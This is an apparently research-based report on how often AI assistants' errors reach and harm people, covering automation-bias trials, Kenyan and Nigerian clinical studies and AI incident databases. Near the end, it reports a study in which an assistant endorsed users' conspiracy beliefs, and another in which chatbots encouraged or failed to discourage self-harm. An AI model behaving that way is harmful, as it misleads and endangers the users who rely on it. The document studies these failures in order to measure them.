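Dratsch proposed showing doctors how confident a system is in each suggestion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again inserted serious errors into the advice for three of them. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for the advice on each case. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

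Doctors who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This gain is about half the 14-point loss in Qazi's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors.

The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the ratings. The ratings probably had the larger effect, because a benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't show a doctor which cases are flawed. Spatharioti's red highlighting, which roughly doubled the share of people who chose the right car, also marked specific doubtful content.

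The ratings may work less well outside the experiment. Researchers had inserted the errors into otherwise good advice, which may have made them easy for other models to spot. Other models sometimes share the errors that a model makes by itself. For example, every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions. A doctor who sees a green light on a shared error could be less careful than one who sees no light.

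### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a find.

Similarly, researchers who study the monitoring of automated systems, such as those in cockpits, say that operators check a reliable system less often and turn to other tasks, so they may overlook one of its occasional failures. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* considers the opposite case, where problems are more common than usual. If AI sorts mammograms so that a radiologist's list contains more cancers, the radiologist may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan.

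Some of this change is sensible. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 2 and considers a missed error five times as bad as a needless correction. With the best threshold for each case, this reader would miss about 24% of errors when one answer in ten is wrong, and 56% when one in fifty is wrong. If the reader kept the lower, one-in-ten threshold when errors were rarer, they would make many more needless corrections for each error caught.

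It is less clear how strongly the rarity of errors affects whether people who use language models miss them. A direct test would show several groups the same errors among different numbers of correct answers. None of the experiments by Dratsch, Qazi, and Shaw and Nave did this.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who happened to encounter more wrong answers were not significantly less confident at the end. They received no feedback, so they may not have noticed how often the chatbot was wrong. If ordinary users don't notice either, their vigilance may depend more on an assistant's reputation than on its actual error rate.

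The miss rate can also rise without people becoming less watchful, because better models may eliminate the obvious errors first. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outscored both the model and people working alone. They suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People using this strategy catch errors only on questions they could have answered alone, so they catch none once the model gets all of those questions right.

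### When a better model leaves fewer errors

The share of all outputs that are wrong and get past the user is the error rate in use times the miss rate, e × m. A new model lowers this share if

e₂ × m₂ < e₁ × m₁

or, rearranged,

m₂ / m₁ < e₁ / e₂

Subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the old and new models. The miss rate must grow by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks by.

Suppose a new model lowers the error rate from 10% to 2%, but the miss rate rises from 30% to 80%. The new model is still an improvement, because the error rate shrinks by a factor of 5 while the miss rate grows by a factor of about 2.7. Missed errors fall from 3.0% of outputs to 1.6%, a drop of a little under half, compared with four fifths for the error rate.

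When a new model lowers the error rate by less, a smaller rise in the miss rate is enough to cancel out the improvement. The table again starts from an old model with a 10% error rate and a 30% miss rate, and shows the miss rate at which a new model would leave as many errors uncaught.

| New error rate | Miss rate that cancels the improvement |
|---|---|
| 8% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 3% | 100% |
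| 2% | None |

Since nobody can miss more than 100% of errors, any new error rate below 3% guarantees an improvement in this example. If people already miss most errors, their miss rate can rise even less. The doctors in Biro's study missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so cutting the number of faulty drafts by more than a third would leave fewer errors in their messages, even if they missed every remaining one.

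The miss rate can also rise because a new model makes fewer obvious errors. Suppose 10% of an old model's answers are wrong, half of them obviously and half subtly, and users miss 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones. Users then miss errors in 5.0% of all answers. A new model that makes only the subtle errors has half the error rate, but users still miss errors in 4.5% of its answers. The improvement is small because users were already catching most of the errors that the new model avoids.

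When a new model replaces an old one, the number of errors users miss can rise only if users become less careful or the new model makes errors that the old one did not. Harm could still increase for other reasons, for instance if people rely on the new model for more questions or riskier ones.

### Experiments with too many errors

In many experiments, the outputs are wrong much more often than a good assistant's would be. The share of wrong outputs was 22% in Biro's study, 25% in Recchia's and 30% in Dratsch's. It was about half in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and also for the doctors in Qazi's first trial who received flawed advice.

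Testing people with more flawed advice than they would normally see makes the total damage look larger than it would be in practice. The doctors in Qazi's study lost 14 points on average when half the advice was flawed, or about 28 points per flawed case if the sound advice did no harm. If only 5% of the advice were flawed and each error did the same damage, the average loss would be 1.4 points.

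Experiments that show people many errors probably understate the miss rate. People who keep running into errors have more reason to be suspicious, so they should catch a larger share than people who rarely see one. This bias may be small where participants never learn that an answer was wrong, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Other features of experiments, such as unfamiliar software and the absence of a real patient, can raise the measured miss rate. Anyone who uses a miss rate from one of these studies should therefore try both higher and lower values.

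## Trials that measured both errors and patient outcomes

If an AI tool helps clinicians make 16% fewer errors, it could prevent 16% of the harm those errors cause, or much less if the errors it prevents are mostly trivial. Researchers can find out which by giving the tool to some clinicians and not others, then counting both errors and harmed patients. They have done this twice at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. A study in Nigeria instead tested whether people who grade care from written notes agree with doctors who have examined the patient.

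### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Clinical officers, who have a three-year medical qualification, see most of Penda's patients. As they fill in a patient's record, the chain's tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI Consult then shows a green tick for no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

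In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. For 5,666 of these visits, 108 doctors rated the notes without being told which officers had the tool. Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after their visit. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

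| | Without AI | With AI | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Visits with a treatment error | 57% | 49% | 13% |
| Patients not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% | 12% |

The share of patients not feeling better fell by about the same relative amount as the error rates. But a difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to make an unplanned return visit or go to another clinic.

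Seeking care elsewhere was a poor sign of bad care, and a trial that relied on this outcome could make worse prescribing look better. Among patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicines they thought they needed.

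Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the group without AI. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm. One patient in each group died after the tool had generated red alerts. The patient in the group without AI was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer never saw the alerts because the tool ran silently in that group for comparison. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen levels. It is unclear whether the infant's officer saw the alerts, which the software did not yet display reliably.

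OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. The company announced in its summary, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), that Penda was already running a randomised trial with PATH, a global health nonprofit, to measure the effect on patients.

### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

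A panel of six Kenyan family doctors then decided which patients' treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem, ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death.

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

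After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the AI. For an outcome this rare, the best estimate is therefore a 23% reduction in failures, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US radio network NPR, reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Treatment failed for slightly more patients in the AI group, though readers could take the quoted phrase to mean that it failed for fewer.

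### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

An adjusted result can be the opposite of what the raw counts show if the two groups contain different mixes of patients. In this invented example, the AI cuts failures by a quarter at each of two clinics.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 2,000 (0.6%) | 28 of 3,500 (0.8%) |
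| **Both clinics** | **102 of 5,000 (2.0%)** | **88 of 5,000 (1.8%)** |

The AI group does worse overall because most of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The Kenyan trial assigned officers, not patients, to the two groups, so the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance is a likely cause. The adjusted result is fairer because it mainly compares patients at the same clinic.

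The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which already favoured the AI. The model did this because there were only 196 failures in total, and many clinics had too few for a reliable estimate of their own.

### How safe was the advice?

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Most of the advice was sound and officers seldom followed all of it, so the panel probably objected mainly to officers not following good advice.

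A review of alerts can't find problems that the tool failed to flag. In three of the safety reports from the 2025 study, the tool had not suggested a safer alternative to the officer's plan. One of those patients received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The 4.2% is therefore the error rate for red alerts only, and the tool's overall error rate could be higher or lower.

Fourteen patients died or were hospitalized in the AI group, compared with 17 in the other group. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, so the similar numbers don't show that using the tool is as safe as working without it.

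Officers had to press a button to consult an earlier version of the tool. A study of that version gives a rare estimate of the later factors in the five-factor formula. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 of the tool's answers from 2024. The doctors judged that 115 answers (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. Officers adopted that advice at least partly in 67 cases (58%), which corresponds to m × a, the share of errors that people miss and act on. A follow-up found that none of the 67 patients came to harm, so the chance of harm (h) was zero in this sample, though with so few cases the true figure could be as high as about 4%.

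The tool also removed or reduced a risk in the officer's own notes in 118 of the visits. By a simple count, it prevented more potential harm than it introduced, but that count gives minor and serious risks equal weight.

### Judging the same patients from notes and in person

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether care that looks better in the notes also looks better to a doctor who has met the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. The workers then received a language model's comments and could revise the plan.

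A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards compared the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The AI never affected anyone's treatment, so the study measures only potential harm.

The health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half. But the doctors who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

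Academic doctors also judged both plans for 59 patients from the written record, which included the on-site doctor's notes and the test results. Abaluck and colleagues selected these patients because the on-site doctor thought the original plan was very harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Share of plans with | Academics: original plan | Academics: change with AI | On-site doctors: original plan | On-site doctors: change with AI |
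|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4% | −15.8 | 93.2% | −3.6 |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 | 90.5% | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 | 47.1% | −6.5 |

Only the improvements that the academics saw are statistically significant. But with so few patients, the on-site doctors' change in errors could be anything from a 13-point fall to a 6-point rise, a range that overlaps with the academics' result. The on-site doctors' judgment of the larger sample of 450 patients is stronger evidence that the AI helped little.

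Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more for them, and the academics valued this more than the on-site doctors did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the future risk. The on-site doctors had talked to the patients and may have doubted they would keep taking the tablets. The study can't show who was right, because untreated high blood pressure usually takes years to cause a stroke or heart attack.

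As a check that didn't depend on opinion, researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The AI led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive, although about 11% of the patients screened had anaemia. Across the three conditions, the AI did not significantly change how often patients would have received the wrong treatment.

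The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow the AI's good advice than its bad advice. The AI made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the on-site doctor's, compared with 58% of the suggestions that health workers followed. They followed 37% of the suggestions that moved the plan towards the doctor's and 34% of those that moved it away. This gives a d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, of only about 0.1. The comparison assumes that the doctor's plan was right and relies on GPT-5 to classify the suggestions.

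### Why patients may not have benefited

Many errors do no harm within two weeks. In the 2025 Penda study, doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI. In the later trial, mostly at the same clinics, treatment failed for only 2% of patients without AI. Even if errors caused all of those failures, only about one in 28 visits with a treatment error would have led to a failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves.

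Some errors do harm too slowly for a 14-day trial to detect. In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist then diagnosed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, she would have sent him home. He might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would then have recorded no treatment failure.

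Later care may also correct errors before they do serious harm, which could help explain why so few patients died or were hospitalized. It is a less convincing explanation for the main result, because the trial counted patients who came back with unresolved symptoms as treatment failures even if the second visit fixed the problem.

Graders may also have rewarded better notes rather than better care. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. Errors in history-taking, which graders can judge only from what the officer writes down, fell by 32%, about twice as much as diagnostic errors. But officers with AI also spent longer with each patient, typically 16 minutes instead of 13, so they may also have done more during the visit.

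The randomised trial also measured some specific decisions, which improved less than the ratings. Officers with AI prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the feverish patients in the analysis, and officers without it to 79%. There was also no significant difference in how often officers prescribed malaria drugs incorrectly or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Most of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. Antibiotic costs were measurably lower with AI, by about 15 cents per patient, which was more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

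### How many patients would a trial need?

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. The value 1.96 sets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

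Suppose treatment failures fell by 16%, the same proportion as diagnostic errors in the 2025 study. The failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.68%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0165) / 0.0032² ≈ 28,000

The trial analysed about 4,700 patients per group. It would need more than 28,000, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the required number of patients by 1.5, and the table includes the same allowance.

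| Failure rate with AI | Relative fall | Patients per group | With allowance for shared officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 50% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 1.68% | 16% | 28,000 | 41,000 |
| 1.92% | 4% | 470,000 | 710,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and its result makes a reduction that large unlikely. If the true reduction was 16%, the trial had only about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The lack of a significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that the AI didn't help.

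The 16% figure may be too high, because it rests on the assumption that every treatment failure results from the kind of error the AI reduces. If only a quarter of failures do, a 16% fall in errors would reduce failures by 4%, which no realistic trial could detect. But failures could fall by more than 16% if the AI is best at preventing serious errors. In the 2025 study, diagnostic errors fell by about 31% in visits where the tool raised a red alert about the diagnosis.

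Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers considered extending their trial but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

### Trials with other outcomes

A trial needs fewer patients if the outcome is more common. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which software examined heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 4.3% of patients in the control group died, compared with 3.6% in the group whose doctors received the warnings.

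That is also a relative fall of 16%. A trial would need about 12,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is less than half the number needed in Kenya, because the outcome was twice as common. The researchers also randomised individual patients instead of doctors, which avoids the extra allowance. This software was not a language model and did one narrow task, so its success is weak evidence about general assistants. It does show that warning doctors about patients who are likely to die can save lives.

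Other researchers choose outcomes that are easier to measure. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in China. A chatbot interviewed some of the patients before they saw a specialist and sent the specialist a report. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own, and these patients found it easier to communicate with the specialist. Specialists wrote similar notes with and without the chatbot, which suggests that they weren't simply copying its conclusions. None of these outcomes shows whether patients became healthier.

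*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which outcomes to measure. Deaths matter more than an outcome such as consultation length, but they are harder to trace to the AI because they have many other causes.

### Can graded errors stand in for harm?

When harm is rare, graded errors may be the only practical measure. Detecting the fall in diagnostic errors from 35% to 29% takes about 1,100 rated visits per group, compared with 28,000 patients for the same relative fall in treatment failures. A clinic choosing between two versions of a tool could run the smaller study every few months, but both versions would probably be obsolete before it finished the larger one.

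The graders in the 2025 study often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement affects both groups and tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, so it doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison.

A preference that all the graders share is a more serious problem. If they favour thorough notes, and the AI makes notes more thorough, the graders will record fewer errors even if patients receive the same care. Using AI as a grader could make this bias worse. In the study by Korom and colleagues, treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% according to the doctors' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the larger effect may arise because another language model had shaped the notes.

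Graders who see only the notes also can't tell what the clinician failed to ask or notice. The Nigerian study is the best evidence that this matters, because the on-site doctors saw almost no improvement in the larger sample. But that study tested a different AI tool, and its health workers had less training than Penda's officers, so the improvement in Kenya may still be real.

Researchers can make error grading more trustworthy by checking a sample against evidence that doesn't come from the notes, as Abaluck and colleagues did with laboratory tests and second examinations. They can also count severe errors separately. In the Nigerian study, the on-site doctors rated 2.9% of the original plans and about 2% of the revised ones as extremely harmful. That difference could be due to chance, but if real, it would matter more to patients than a similar fall in minor errors.

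## Turning incident reports into harm rates

A trial with thousands of patients will probably miss a harm that affects one user in a million. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, so some will suffer such harms. A few of these cases become *incidents*, recorded events in which an AI system reportedly caused or contributed to harm. To turn incidents into a harm rate, researchers also need to know how much people used the system and what share of the harms were recorded, but incident reports seldom include either.

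### Who collects the reports

Two public databases supply most of the figures, and both rely largely on news stories. Volunteers send articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), where human editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 1,460 incidents for the AIID and 9,218 for the OECD monitor.

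Neither total is a count of injuries. The AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", so it includes unproven allegations and cases where nobody was hurt. The OECD monitor can list one event several times, because it may treat articles that appear more than four days apart as separate incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

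Lawsuits reach the databases as court filings or press stories. They usually name a victim and a product, but they present one side's allegations.

AI companies have better information because they can see both the conversations and the number of users, but they choose what to publish. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. As of May 2026, Google had not released an equivalent figure for Gemini.

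### Reports required by law

New laws oblige some companies to report incidents to governments, but none of the laws in the table requires those reports to be public.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | Yes |
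| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No, starts in 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The reports go to national authorities, which must notify the European Commission. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

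Even then, many harms from chatbots may fall outside the duty. The first group of high-risk systems covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A general chatbot that tells a woman at home to double her warfarin does not clearly belong to any of these fields. Her case wouldn't meet SB 53's threshold of catastrophic harm either. For the next few years, researchers outside government will still depend mainly on press reports, court records and what companies choose to disclose.

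### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of recording

Exposure is N in the five-factor formula, and harm per exposure is the product of the other four factors (e × m × a × h). The identity holds only if each record describes one real harm, so researchers must first remove duplicates and near misses.

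Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite counts from Stanford's AI Index of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. They take this as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. They may be right, but the counts can't establish it because use of AI also grew. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady between those dates, it averaged about 2.6 times as many weekly users in 2025 as in 2024.

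The table shows what the 55% rise would imply about harm per use under different assumptions. ChatGPT's growth is only a rough guide because the incidents also involve driverless cars, deepfakes and other systems.

| Change in use | Change in chance of recording | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% |
| 2.6 times | None | Down 40% |
| 2.6 times | Doubled | Down 70% |
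| 2.6 times | Halved | Up 20% |

The chance that a harm is recorded could easily have changed. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI played a part, and someone has to make a record. That record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If growing press attention and public awareness raised the share of cases passing each stage by 8% in a year, recorded incidents would rise by 59% with no change in use or danger.

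Some harms are much more likely than others to pass all six stages. A shocking reply from a US chatbot can be in the news within days, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear in a database, even if it harms thousands of people.

### Errors that nobody reports

People who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain about it, so complaints and negative ratings come only from errors that users notice. The most convincing errors produce the fewest reports.

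Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 obvious errors and 1,000 subtle ones. Users miss 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones, and one in ten of those who notice an error complains. The company receives 90 complaints about obvious errors and 10 about subtle ones, although users missed nine times as many subtle errors. If an update then makes half of the obvious errors subtle, complaints fall from 100 to 60 while missed errors rise from 1,000 to 1,400. A company that judged the update by the number of complaints would think the assistant had improved.

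In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for unreported failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. An AI model labelled 63% of the conversations as failures, counting misunderstood requests as well as wrong answers. The user gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failures, clearly objected in 12%, and gave mixed signs in the other 9%.

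Some users may have seen the problem and left without comment, so the 79% figure is not a miss rate. Most of the conversations also contained only one user message, so the user never replied to the answer. In longer conversations, users made no visible objection to 50% of the failures. The labels are also uncertain. A second AI model agreed with 94% of them, but both models judged from the same summary of each conversation.

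When Potts and Sudhof gave newer models 2,000 of the old prompts, the models failed less than 10% of the time, compared with about 42% for the original answers. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the test made this almost inevitable because each conversation ended with the model's answer.

Visible failures were especially common in software development, where users can often tell that code doesn't work. Complaints therefore tend to overrepresent programming errors relative to errors in subjects that users can't easily check. Fabricated citations in court filings are also unusually likely to be discovered, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look them up.

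Some people remain convinced even after acting on a false belief. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.05% showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory that the assistant had endorsed. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Conversations with more potential for this kind of harm also received higher approval ratings.

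By contrast, users who had sent emotional messages drafted by Claude often came back to say they regretted it. The study could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so its estimates are probably too low. Even so, 0.05% of the sample is about 700 conversations, roughly half the number of incidents in the AIID. Not all of these users suffered serious consequences.

An error can still enter the records if the injury is dramatic enough that someone traces its cause. The man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide didn't know the advice was bad, but his hospital stay led others to investigate. Errors that cause mild or delayed harm are less likely to prompt an investigation.

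### Asking a precise question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working with incomplete records. An analyst starts by writing a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and what period to cover. For the warfarin example, the question might be how many people on blood thinners who ask a chatbot about a missed dose take a double dose each year.

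The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods to see which grew faster. Comparing periods removes any bias that stays constant. If a database records 2% of harms in both periods, its counts are fifty times too low, but the percentage change between them is correct. The comparison is misleading if that share changes.

The quality of the evidence determines how to make each estimate:

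1. Use a direct measurement if an authoritative source has one, such as a registry of vehicle crashes.
2. Otherwise, combine partial sources, such as a survey and a census.
3. If there are no usable figures, ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Decline to give an estimate if the experts can't agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom.

The last step keeps the analyst from treating missing data as evidence of safety. If both trends are clear enough, the analyst can use their directions to place the problem in one of four categories.

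| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

"Mitigating" can be a misleading label, because total harm still rises if exposure grows faster than harm per exposure falls.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

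They began by searching the AIID with a language model, which also estimated how many harms each entry described. The search found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose much more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

Two of the 12 entries account for almost all of this jump. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared to be designed to promote harm. Of the other ten, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and one covered a general warning from psychologists.

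One of the two large entries counts users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures exposure, since the chatbot may have responded well to them. The other counts personas rather than conversations, so neither entry counts the event in the question. A single company announcement can add thousands of supposed harms to the total without anyone else having been hurt. This makes the count too unreliable to use even as a minimum for the true amount of harm, which is how Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts.

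For their main estimate, they instead combined ChatGPT's user numbers with its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the US. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to estimate how many conversations concerned suicide or self-harm.

To estimate how many of those went badly, they used OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about self-harm. The share of undesired responses was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

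| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled while the share of undesired responses fell by about 44%, so the problem counts as "mitigating". When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, the problem was "mitigating" in only 59% of simulations and "escalating" in 10%. In the other 32%, the trends were too close to classify.

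The improvement in the bottom row comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, so it is a change in a tested error rate. Because OpenAI chose challenging conversations for these tests, the 60% figure is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. This is a particular concern for companion apps popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases.

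The 4 million is the number of conversations with an error, not the number of injuries, because the calculation includes only the first two of the five factors, exposure and the error rate (N × e).

For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to classify the trend. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and their failed attempts usually go unreported.

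### A model borrowed from public health

Epidemiologists often have to track a disease when doctors report cases late or not at all. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt epidemiological methods to the AIID. The full model estimates how many recent incidents have yet to reach the database, adjusts for growth in use, and removes changes that follow public attention, measured by Google searches. It then assigns each month to one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control.

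Driverless cars provided a chance to check the AI Incident Database (AIID) against better records. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month.

The two sets of monthly counts were only weakly correlated (r = 0.12), and allowing for delays in press coverage did little to strengthen the correlation. When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases separately from each source, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance (kappa of 0.06).

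This comparison may be unfair to the AIID, because the state counts minor scrapes that newspapers wouldn't cover. A comparison with injury crashes alone would be fairer. This comparison also tested the model's corrections only partially, since mileage figures were available for only part of the period. In the years with mileage figures, the number of AIID incidents was flat while incidents per mile appeared to fall, though the fall could be due to chance.

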